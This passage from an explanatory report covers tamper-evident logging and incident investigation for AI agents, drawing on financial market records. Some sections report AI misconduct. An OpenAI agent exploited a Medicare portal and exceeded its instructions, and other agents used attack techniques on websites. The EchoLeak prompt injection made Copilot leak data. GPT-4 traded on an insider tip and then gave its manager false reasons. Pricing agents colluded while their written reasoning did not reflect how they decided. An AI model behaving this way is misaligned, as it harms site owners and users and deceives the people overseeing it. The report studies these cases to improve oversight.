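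The delegation entry links the logs and protects against changes. It identifies the agent that asked for the work and includes the hash of the request in that agent's log. In the travel booking, the second company's log would contain a hash from the travel company's log. If the travel company later rewrote its request to add a $600 limit it had never sent, the hashes would no longer match.

The recorder groups records into batches, which held 100 records each in the main tests. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash represents the whole batch, a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that one record was in a batch of 100, the company needs to show only that record and about seven hashes, so someone investigating one booking doesn't have to see the other 99 records. The recorder then combines the batch's final hash with the previous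 batch's and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite.

The researchers tested the design mainly on simulated agent activity:

- **Speed:** the full system took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, against about 20 for plain logging. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare a code for publication.
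- **Storage:** each event took 512 bytes instead of 272.
- **Publication:** the projected cost for 100,000 events was $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

These delays are trivial for an agent that spends several seconds on each step. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding tasks and found a similar pattern, though none involved one agent delegating work to another.

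A test for tampering edited and deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the final record because no later record contained its hash. Adding the batch codes exposed all the changes. Only the published codes could expose a company that showed two versions of its log to different people.

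The structured fields also made the logs easier to search. In one simulated incident, the task was to find which safety check had examined a harmful command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the questions themselves, and compared their system with plain logs instead of commercial monitoring tools.

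The researchers argue that a public blockchain is worth using when companies haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. That seems right for companies with no existing relationship, but the travel company and the second company have a contract. They could send each other their latest hash once a day, or pay a timestamping service to keep both. The researchers didn't test such alternatives, but they accept that these may be cheaper for companies that already work together.

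The recorder isn't designed to guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder won't appear in the chain, and an agent with enough access to its own computer could switch the recorder off. Companies should therefore run the recorder where the agent has no permission to change it, such as in a separate system that passes the agent's requests to outside tools. If the agent reaches the airline without going through that system, the airline's own log may be the only record of the contact.

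## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Investigators need good records and need to know what to search for. The investigation of the Flash Crash, the sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on 6 May 2010, had trouble with both. Regulators' records of share trading were scattered and incomplete. Their records of futures trading were much better, but prosecutors took almost five years to charge a trader who had been placing false orders that day.

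### Two markets on one afternoon

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The most important one that day was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, whose records included an account code for the buyer and seller in every trade. By 11 May, five days after the crash, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler could tell Congress about one trader who had sold without buying from about 2:32 to 2:51 p.m. and accounted for about 9% of the volume in that time.

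Share trading was harder to reconstruct because its records were split between OATS and the exchanges' own systems. SEC staff had to collect order and trade data from several organisations, make it comparable, and interview trading firms to find out why they had stopped buying and selling. A preliminary report on 18 May described the price movements and listed possible causes. The final joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

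Some of the difference between five days and five months arose because finding one large seller is easier than explaining a market-wide collapse. But the CFTC's data was also easier to work with, because it didn't have to link handovers or convert formats.

The joint report described a chain of events:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
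2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them. They also traded rapidly with each other. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.
3. In 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.
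5. Many firms that normally traded shares had meanwhile paused their systems or withdrawn. With few real offers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a cent and others at $100,000.

### What account codes made possible

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun studied the futures side in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They had every E-mini trade from 6 May and the three days before it, with a code for each account, so they could track each account's holdings through the day and sort 15,422 accounts by behaviour. Some accounts mostly bought, others mostly sold, and some did both while holding very little for long.

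The high-frequency group had only 16 accounts, and the researchers found that they traded the same way during the crash as before it. They bought a little, sold soon afterwards, and never built up holdings large enough to absorb the investor's sales. This is evidence against the idea that the trading programs malfunctioned, and the researchers could not have found it from prices and volumes alone.

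But the data contained only completed trades, so they could not reveal spoofing. They also covered only one contract, so an account that bought futures while selling the equivalent shares would have looked like an ordinary buyer.

The CAT would fill some of these gaps, but it doesn't cover futures, so investigators reconstructing a similar crash today would still have to join it to separate futures records.

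### Five years to find the false orders

On 21 April 2015, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of years of spoofing, including on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC, his software kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours that day. It changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times to keep them from trading, and none had traded when it cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. The authorities estimated that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell.

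The exchange had Sarao's orders in its records all along, and had contacted him on the day of the crash to remind him that orders must be genuine. But the investigators in 2010 wanted to know who had sold so much, which meant looking at completed trades. Finding a spoofer requires searching for large orders that repeatedly moved away from the market price and never traded. According to press accounts, a trader outside the government spotted the pattern in market data and reported it to the CFTC.

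Regulators also had less reason to look for spoofing when the crash happened, because Congress did not make it a specific offence until July 2010, and the ban took effect a year later.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but that doesn't establish whether he helped cause the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined detailed order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and thought it highly unlikely that he did. Prices fell fastest after his software had cancelled the orders. Investigators can sometimes prove from records that someone broke the law without being able to tell how much difference it made.

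### What regulators have done with the CAT

When the SEC reviewed its data sources in April 2026, the CAT was the only one that gave regulators order-level information across markets.

The SEC used CAT data to study the events of January 2021, when shares in the video-game retailer GameStop rose more than tenfold in a few weeks. Its staff counted fewer than 10,000 accounts trading the stock on a typical day at the start of the month and nearly 900,000 on 27 January. They also compared purchases by investors who had bet against GameStop with everyone else's, and found that those investors made a small part of the total. Many people believed that the price had risen mainly because these investors had to buy shares to limit their losses.

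That report came out in October 2021, nearly nine months after the events. It covered far more than the trading data, so its timing is weak evidence of how fast the CAT was. But the delay does show that a single database doesn't guarantee a quick public explanation.

Enforcement staff have also used the CAT. In December 2022 the SEC charged an employee of a large asset manager and an outside trader with making at least $47 million by front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's large order. The SEC credited the CAT with helping to uncover the scheme.

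Brokers' trade groups and Hester Peirce, who opposed the CAT as an SEC commissioner, have argued that regulators haven't shown enough benefit to justify the system's cost and its intrusion on investors' privacy. The front-running case doesn't settle the argument, because front-running leaves completed trades, which regulators could have investigated with electronic blue sheets once they suspected the two men. The CAT makes suspects easier to find, because staff can search everyone's trading without asking each broker for data.

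To measure that advantage, regulators would have to estimate how many cases they would have missed or closed late without the CAT, and a list of successful cases can't provide that estimate. In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked about the CAT's regulatory purpose and mentioned "demonstrated regulatory needs" as a reason for possible changes, so the agency was treating the question as open.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

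In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a different agency from Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

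Most accounts date the access to 18 June, but Information Age gives 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Both dates are right, because it was still 18 June in the United States. Logs that cover more than one country should record times in a single time zone, usually UTC.

The rest of the timeline, with Australian dates, is:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the access. The company found it while reviewing past activity after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
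- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff read the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirmed that its website had a vulnerability and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency.
- **22 September:** Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a report on a blog that follows AI incidents.

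The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI documented the incident after about 55 days and told no one in Australia for another 29. Better detection would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI says the second occurred because it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and it has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI had the evidence from June, just as the futures exchange had Sarao's orders from 2010. In both cases, nobody noticed it until someone had a reason to look for that kind of behaviour. The OpenAI review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far too many for people to read. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

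A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have recognised the incident. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such contact could be hard to recognise, because an agent misusing a public web page sends requests that may look much like normal browsing.

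### Whether the agent bypassed anything

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got around repeated blocks on its requests and gained unauthorised access to non-public files. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also reported that Albanese described an agent trying different techniques until it got in.

The next day, the news site The Record published a different explanation in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), based on old copies of the website's code in the Internet Archive. The site had added a login page in March 2025, but its code sent anyone using the statistics service to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent might have gone where the site directed it. Martin also suggested that the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server could have been charts, which the site created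 automatically whenever a visitor asked for one.

At that point neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Ministers then published OpenAI's email in late September, and on 23 November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

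This counts against the most innocent explanation. A visitor who only follows a site's links doesn't make its server run instructions, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its model had done. Services Australia's staff also confirmed a vulnerability. But the agent may still have come in through the guest entrance without breaking in, then exploited a fault once inside, in which case Albanese and Martin would each be partly right.

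The public still can't check this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the findings. The documents given to parliament are correspondence, and Information Age's account of them doesn't mention an activity log from the agent.

The table lists the records that could settle each point. The choice of records is inferred from the accounts.

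| Question | What people have said | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent get around a block? | Albanese described repeated refusals; Martin found a guest entrance with no password | The agent's exact requests and the server's replies; the website's settings on 18 June |
| What did it write to the server? | Martin suggested automatic charts; OpenAI described a test file | The file's contents and creation time; the request that created it |
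| Were the files it read really non-public? | Albanese called them non-public; Martin found internal file names in the site's public code | A list of the files the server sent, compared with those any visitor could open |
| Did it reach personal data? | OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it did | The server's own log of everything it sent |
| Did it exceed its instructions? | OpenAI has said that it did | The task, the agent's standing instructions and its permissions |

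The website's settings matter because the code Martin examined came from an archived copy made in April 2025, 14 months before the incident, and someone could have changed the site in between. A server log would also be better evidence about personal data than the agent's log, because OpenAI's recorder might not have captured everything the server sent.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Eight days later, its chief strategy officer told parliament that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to". The agent's instructions could show whether OpenAI had directed it to enter the portal, but not whether it was authorised to, because only Services Australia could give that authorisation.

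Some useful evidence came from organisations that were not involved in the incident. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce used public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, to identify agents probing other websites in May and June. They linked the agents to activity that others had attributed to OpenAI. The agents had used recognised attack techniques, such as entering database commands into a web form, while working on ordinary research tasks. This makes a deliberate workaround at the Medicare portal more plausible but doesn't prove it.

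### Looking for the cause

Even a complete sequence of events leaves the question of why the agent behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues, whose list of records for investigators came up earlier, base that list on a theory of how incidents happen. They adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. For AI agents they propose three kinds:

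- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, training methods and standing instructions. They also include its scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in handling the task. The agent may miss a piece of information, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly.

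Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive" to classify what went wrong in the agent's behaviour, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. Cognitive errors come immediately before the harm, and system and contextual factors make them more likely.

The table applies their scheme to the Medicare incident. The possible causes are illustrations, because nobody has published enough evidence to choose between them.

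| Kind of cause | Possible cause in the Medicare incident | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded the agent for getting data despite obstacles | Training documents, standing instructions, change logs, records from the scaffolding |
| Contextual | The task called for data the site did not publish, and the site had a vulnerability | The user's request, web pages the agent read, the tool's permissions, errors and state |
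| Cognitive | The agent treated a refusal as a technical fault instead of a limit on what it could do | The agent's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

Records of the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the times of events can be relevant to all three kinds of cause, so they are a sensible priority when an investigator can't get every record.

Different kinds of causes need different repairs. OpenAI could change the agent's training, restrict its access to the internet, or block certain kinds of request. Services Australia could fix the website whatever the agent's reasons were. An incident can need all of these repairs, so investigators shouldn't stop at the first cause they find.

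System factors can be hard to identify even with full access. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. The company thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have caused the problem in combination. A change log would list those changes but not show which ones contributed to the problem.

With public information alone, investigators can do much less. In the EchoLeak case, security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. The email was the contextual factor, and the failure of Microsoft's software to filter it was a system factor. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had misclassified the email's hidden commands as the user's own, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have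 needed the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to investigate that.

### A test for reconstructing one decision

Trading firms that use AI agents face both halves of this problem, because they have to account for trades as well as for the agents that made them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on agents built with language models that trade or support trading. They asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. For this they looked for five things:

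- the information the agent used, with times
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link from the order to the intention or authorisation behind it
- the model's version and settings
- any human approval, change or referral

None of the reviewed studies recorded all five, and the most any of them recorded was three. For example, one live contest in which models traded real money kept the agents' inputs, their reasoning and the connection to each order.

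The result describes what researchers recorded, and trading firms may keep more. It is also provisional, because some studies were classified from abstracts or summaries. Even so, the imbalance was consistent. Studies often recorded agents' explanations and time-stamped inputs, but rarely recorded who had approved an order or checked the agent's account against outside records.

In the travel booking, the five items would be the traveller's request and the fares, the second agent's reasons for choosing a fare, the link between the $900 charge and the approved booking, the model and its settings, and any human approval. The market's order trail has a good equivalent for the link but not for the reasons or the model.

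Ren and colleagues rank evidence by how much the agent could influence it. From lowest to highest, the ranking is the agent's account, the firm's internal records, and confirmation from an outside organisation. They illustrate this with an invented agent that believes it bought 3,000 shares, while its broker's statement shows 2,800.

Their invented agent also shows why examining one decision may not be enough. It reads an altered headline, stores the belief that a company's prospects are good, and buys shares on two later days. When a loss prompts a review, the investigator has to trace the trades back to the headline, then find every other trade that relied on the same belief. An agent's memory therefore needs its own records, showing when the agent stored and used each item. If the second company's agent had stored the rule "price limits exclude tax" after one booking, the rule could have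 affected every later traveller with a limit.

Reviewers who wait for losses can miss many such errors. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers changed a trading agent's decisions, but half of the successful attacks caused no loss. Reviewers could find those decisions only by sampling transactions that seemed to have gone well.

Incidents involving several agents are even harder to reconstruct. In a test on failed tasks, the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Investigators should treat such a tool's answer as a suggestion about where to start.

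### Running the agent again

If an airline's booking software makes a mistake, an engineer can often reproduce it by running the software again with the same input. This is less reliable for AI agents, because a language model usually generates each piece of its output partly at random.

Ren and colleagues report a study in which agents ran more than 4,700 times on three financial tasks, repeating each with identical inputs. Small models gave almost perfectly repeatable results but were only 20% to 42% accurate. The most capable models repeated their results between 50% and 96% of the time. A model can be consistently wrong, so successful replay doesn't show that the decision was sound.

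Suppose the second company's agent exceeds a $600 limit in 20% of runs on the inputs from the traveller's booking. A single replay has an 80% chance of staying within the limit. If runs are independent, the chance that all n replays stay within it is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11% for ten replays and 1% for twenty. An investigator therefore needs many replays before concluding that an agent doesn't usually make a particular mistake.

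Replay becomes more useful when the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose the agent exceeds the spending limit in 5 of 100 runs when the travel company's message includes the limit, and in 70 of 100 when the message leaves it out. That would be strong evidence that leaving out the limit makes overspending more likely. It wouldn't prove that the omission caused this traveller's $900 charge, since the agent sometimes overspends even when the message includes the limit.

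The replay must also use the same model, settings and tool responses. The model version that made the decision may no longer be available, but if the log records which version it was, the investigator can at least tell that the replay used a different one.

Tool responses are harder to replay because the investigator can't ask the airline for last month's fares and has to use saved replies. If the agent makes a different request this time, there is no saved reply. The investigator can invent one or use a simulated airline, but from then on the replay shows only what might have happened. Replaying a market crash has the same limit. An exchange can feed old orders through its software and get the same trades, but it can't find out what traders would have done at different prices.

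### Evidence of intent

Market records show actions, and investigators have to infer the reasons. When the customer who ordered 1,000 shares cancels the last 300, the CAT receives the same kind of report as when a spoofer cancels an order. Repetition can make an innocent explanation unlikely, especially if a trader keeps cancelling large orders on one side of the market after trading on the other. But honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices change quickly.

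Prosecutors had better evidence against Sarao than his trading pattern. He had emailed programmers to ask for software that would cancel an order if the market price came close to it, so there was a record of what he wanted the program to do from before it ran.

An AI agent's instructions provide similar evidence. If the second company told its agent to prefer expensive tickets because they paid a higher commission, that instruction would show more about the company's intentions than thousands of bookings would. Investigators should therefore get the original instructions and any later changes, with dates, ideally in a form that would reveal tampering.

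The agent's written reasoning can give an incomplete or false account of why it acted. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to make money and received an illegal insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason. Even the strongest instruction against illegal trading did not quite eliminate such trades. An auditor who relied on the agent's reports would have accepted false explanations for most of the trades.

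Those reports were written for a manager, but the reasoning a model writes while working isn't always reliable either. In a study of agents setting prices, the model that colluded most openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it decided. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Reading the reasoning would not have been enough to detect the harm.

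The records may also contain less reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because an investigator can test many of its claims. If the second agent wrote that it chose a $900 ticket because the traveller wanted free changes, the investigator can check the traveller's message for that request. If the request isn't there, the investigator knows the explanation is false but not why the agent chose the ticket. The investigator would then rerun the agent, removing one possible influence at a time, such as a line in the standing instructions, to see whether it still chooses the expensive ticket.

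## Where records are kept and who may read them

An investigator can check what a traveller asked for only if somebody kept the message and will hand it over. Financial regulators get their records in three ways. US firms send order records to a central store, the CAT, every day. Under the older blue-sheet system, brokers keep the records and send extracts when regulators ask. Europe combines the two approaches. Firms report completed trades daily, while firms and exchanges keep order records and provide them when a regulator asks.

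### One order in three systems

If the customer places the 1,000-share order on a Monday, the CAT should have all twelve reports, linked and corrected, by Thursday. A regulator can then read them without contacting either broker. The reports show the 300 cancelled shares but not the customer's name.

A regulator using blue sheets has to choose a broker, a security and a period before sending a request. Brokers normally have ten business days to reply, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release. The reply includes the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, but it covers only the 700 shares bought.

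In Europe, the brokers would report the purchases to a national regulator by the end of Tuesday. EU law requires an individual customer's name, birth date and national identity code. The record of the 300 cancelled shares stays with the exchange, which must keep it for at least five years. EU rules set standard formats for the order records of exchanges and high-frequency trading firms, so a regulator who requests files from several of them avoids much of the conversion work that slowed American investigators before the CAT.

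| | CAT | Blue sheets | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Next day, with corrections two days later | About two weeks after a request | Next day for trades; on request for orders |
| Completeness | All orders in US stocks and listed options, with customer codes in place of names | Completed trades only, but with names; also covers bonds | Completed trades with names; orders held separately |
| Exposure to theft | One very large target | Many brokers' systems, plus the replies that regulators store | Names and trades at national regulators; orders spread across firms |
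| Searching without a stated suspicion | Anyone's orders, in one search | Possible, but only by asking each broker | Anyone's completed trades; orders only by asking |

The last row describes practice more than law. A US regulator needs neither a warrant nor evidence of wrongdoing to send a blue-sheet request. But each request takes work and alerts the broker, so regulators are less tempted to browse the records.

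European regulators routinely receive traders' identities but not their orders. This suits a search for insider dealing, where the trades went through and investigators need to know who made them. American regulators now receive orders without identities, which suits a search for spoofing, where the evidence is in orders that never traded.

### How the CAT lost its customers' names

The plan the SEC approved in 2016 required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, full birth dates, tax numbers and account numbers. The CAT would store this information separately from the orders, and regulators could look up the person behind a suspicious trade.

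In March 2020 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report tax numbers, account numbers and full birth dates. Brokers still had to report a name, an address, a birth year and the transformed tax number that produces the CCID. Regulators could see this information from 17 March 2023 (ThinkAdvisor, 2023). By that October, Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, was suggesting that regulators might have gone too far and could collect less. He publicly called for the change in January 2025, in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*.

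The SEC agreed the next month. Its *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) let brokers stop reporting names, addresses and birth years for people with US tax numbers. The exchanges and FINRA had declared the customer database complete only seven months earlier.

The exemption was optional and did not cover foreign customers or companies. In March 2025, Cook pointed out in *Eliminating All PII from CAT* that the system therefore still held personal data. Even the files on companies often included individuals' names and birth dates.

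On 13 January 2026 the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the reporting of every customer's name, address and birth year, and of companies' employer identification numbers. The employer numbers have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, and brokers reported them in plain text, so a broker could have entered a person's tax number in that field by mistake.

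The same order required the CAT's operators to delete the personal data they already held. The SEC had to exempt the exchanges and FINRA from a rule that would have made them keep it. The operators planned to hide the old names from regulators first, then stop processing new ones, then reject any file that contained names. They would begin the deletion nine to twelve months after moving the remaining data to a new system, and it would take two or three months. The exchanges and FINRA were still making the changes in April 2026, so some of the old names could still be in storage in 2027.

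A further order, in March 2026, removed the large-trader numbers from the CAT's requirements as well.

### What regulators gave up

To find out who placed the 1,000-share order, an investigator now looks up the account codes (FDIDs) linked to the customer's CCID, then asks a broker for the name behind one of those accounts. Even if the customer has accounts at five brokers, the investigator needs to ask only one, because all the codes belong to the same person.

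The exchanges have gone back to blue-sheet requests for this, and they use the CAT to work out which broker to ask about which account. Blue sheets have no field for an FDID or a CCID, so regulators can't automatically join the replies to the CAT's records.

The operators said the extra time would rarely matter. The SEC reported that its staff found the difference could be "material" but generally did not delay examinations and investigations.

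Regulators also lost the ability to search by name or address, which may matter more. Suppose five people in one house each buy options in a company the day before a takeover. They have five CCIDs, and nothing in the CAT now connects them. An address search could have grouped them before anyone suspected a link, but an investigator now has to pick out the five trades first and then ask the brokers where each customer lives. The SEC accepted that regulators might change or abandon some work because collecting the information would take too long.

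Regulators also used names and birth years to spot foreign customers with more than one CCID. The CAT still marks these customers as foreign, but an investigator may have to contact many brokers to find all of one person's accounts. The SEC conceded that this could delay its efforts to act quickly and covertly.

Trade groups want a new system for regulators to request customers' names. FIF proposed that FINRA run it. A regulator would submit an account code, and the broker would return the customer's details. In June 2026 SIFMA asked the SEC to build a separate request system and retire blue sheets for stocks and listed options.

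Their case is partly about security. FIF says that one blue-sheet reply can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, each attached to particular trades. The CAT never held tax numbers in that form. If regulators send more blue-sheet requests because the CAT has no names, some of the risk will have moved to a less protected system. A regulator who asks for one customer's name should receive only that name.

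### The surveillance argument

Critics object to the CAT's existence as well as its contents. In April 2024 a group of investors and organisations sued the SEC in a federal court in Texas, in a case now called *Davidson v. Atkins*. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026) argue that the SEC collects records of every American investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing and without clear authority from Congress. They say this violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The SEC maintains that the CAT is lawful.

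The case has made little progress. In June 2025 the SEC asked the court to pause it while the agency considered changes to the CAT, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* (2024). In February 2026 the court extended the pause until 15 July. The SEC's November proposal would rescind Rule 613, the rule behind the CAT, but it would also send the data to the SEC or a body the agency designates, so it would do little to address the complaint about government collection.

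The older law favours the SEC. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in records their bank kept about them, and brokers' records look similar. More recent decisions about mobile phones have weakened that position. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes how a federal court in Mississippi rejected warrants for "tower dumps", which give police data on every phone that connected to a mobile mast. The court relied partly on *Chatrie v. United States*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that police conduct a search when they ask a company which phones were in an area. It also relied on a 2024 appeals court ruling that the search itself, not only its results, must be narrow. That appeals court also covers Texas, so the judge in *Davidson* has to take its rulings into account.

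None of these cases concerned share trading. A list of share purchases reveals less than a phone's movements, which can show where someone worships or sleeps. Investors also deal through brokers whose records regulators have inspected for decades. But the plaintiffs can argue that the CAT resembles a tower dump in one important way, because the government gathers everyone's data before looking for suspects.

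Replacing names with codes only partly answers the privacy objections. SIFMA told the SEC that once a regulator learns who is behind a customer's code (CCID), it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange holds that the codes pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information. SIFMA's argument is stronger, since a code that can be linked to a name on request protects customers more from a thief than from the regulator who can make the request.

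A code can also identify someone without any request. Company directors in the United States have to publish their trades in their own company's shares. A person with access to the CAT could match one published sale to its order by date, size and price, and then read the director's other trades under the same CCID.

### What identity is for

Defenders of the CAT say that regulators can use identity data to expose schemes spread over many accounts. WatersTechnology's *SEC attorney defends personal information in the Cat* reports that Hugh Beck, an SEC adviser, argued that regulators needed biographical data to do detailed analysis and spot financial crime. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the 2026 order because it would make manipulators harder to identify.

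However, regulators can detect most schemes that span brokers without seeing names. If a trader enters false buy orders through one broker and sells through another, the shared CCID links the orders. Names mainly help when several people act together or when a customer has more than one CCID.

The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, wants regulators to give up the CCID as well. In June 2026 it proposed relying on order data with each broker's own account codes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported. This would weaken surveillance far more than removing names would, because the two halves of the scheme would appear under unrelated codes and regulators would be as unable to connect them as they were in 2012.

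Another commenter, Data Boiler Technologies, would keep regulators out of the CAT until market data or an exchange's own analysis showed signs of trouble. That would limit browsing, but if a scheme is split in two, each half may look innocent until someone links them by customer.

To prevent misuse, the CAT limits access by role and logs what users do, and its rules allow searches only for regulatory purposes. In its concept release, the SEC asks whether a regulator should also have to meet some standard before searching, whether AI could detect misuse in the logs, and how to stop an employee from monitoring someone out of personal or political hostility. It also asks whether to publish the number of users and their purposes, which would give outsiders some idea of how often regulators search.

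### A target for thieves

The other complaint is that so much data in one place will attract thieves. Randall reports that the American Securities Association's president called the CAT a "honeypot". In April 2026 the association warned that criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an AI model that is good at hacking, to attack the database and steal identities in bulk, according to Accounting Today's *Mythos poses risk to SEC market-tracking database, group says*.

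The association also cites the SEC's own lapses. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) describes one that the agency's inspector general made public on 15 July. An employee working from home opened records of an active investigation without authorization and let her adult son look at them. He photographed the screen and posted a picture on X. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

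An SEC attorney secretly recorded a whistleblower interview and put the recording through an unapproved AI transcription service, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Former SEC Attorney recorded a whistleblower interview* (2026). The office's *Former Division of Enforcement attorney resigned while under investigation* reports that another attorney sent more than 500 emails containing non-public information to and from a personal account over four years, including some that identified whistleblowers.

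None of these lapses involved the CAT. They involved people who already had access, so stronger defences against outside hackers would not have stopped them. The number of people with access to the CAT therefore matters. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the system must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once, but this is a capacity requirement and the actual number of users may differ.

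Removing names is useful against this kind of lapse. A photograph of a CAT screen would now show codes instead of a neighbour's name and address. Better Markets objected that criminals could still steal the same personal details from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that it was dealing with the risk it could control. It could have kept the names and paid for stronger encryption, but decided this would be expensive and still leave a serious risk.

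The decision may soon be harder to reverse. Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reported that on 30 June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to keep personal data out of the CAT.

### Why agent logs can't shed their sensitive part

The SEC could remove names from the CAT because they were in separate fields, and an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00 means the same without a name. The private material in an AI agent's log can't be separated from the evidence this way, because the same conversations, documents and web pages are both.

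Suppose the traveller had written: "I need to be in Houston by 12 May for my second round of treatment. Please keep it under $600, and don't use my work email, since I'm the only dentist in town and people talk." The message contains no name, but anyone who knows the town could identify the writer. Software that removed everything revealing would leave little besides the $600 limit. An investigator might need the removed details, since the treatment date could explain why the agent chose a $900 flight that arrived in time.

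The recorder can replace passwords and access keys with labels such as "airline account 3", because an investigator needs to know which account the agent used but not the password. It should do this before storing anything, because a thief who finds a working password in a log can act as the agent as well as read its records. Some passwords will still end up in the log when an agent copies them into ordinary text.

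### A thin index and a local store

One option is to split the log in two. A short index would list what agents did, using fixed fields and codes in place of names. Investigators could search this index widely. The company that produced the full content would keep it and open it only for a stated incident. Sharif's draft format already allows deployers to keep raw data in a separate, restricted system. The rest of this design is inferred from the market systems.

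The table shows what each part would contain for the travel booking.

| Step | In the index | In the company's own store |
|---|---|---|
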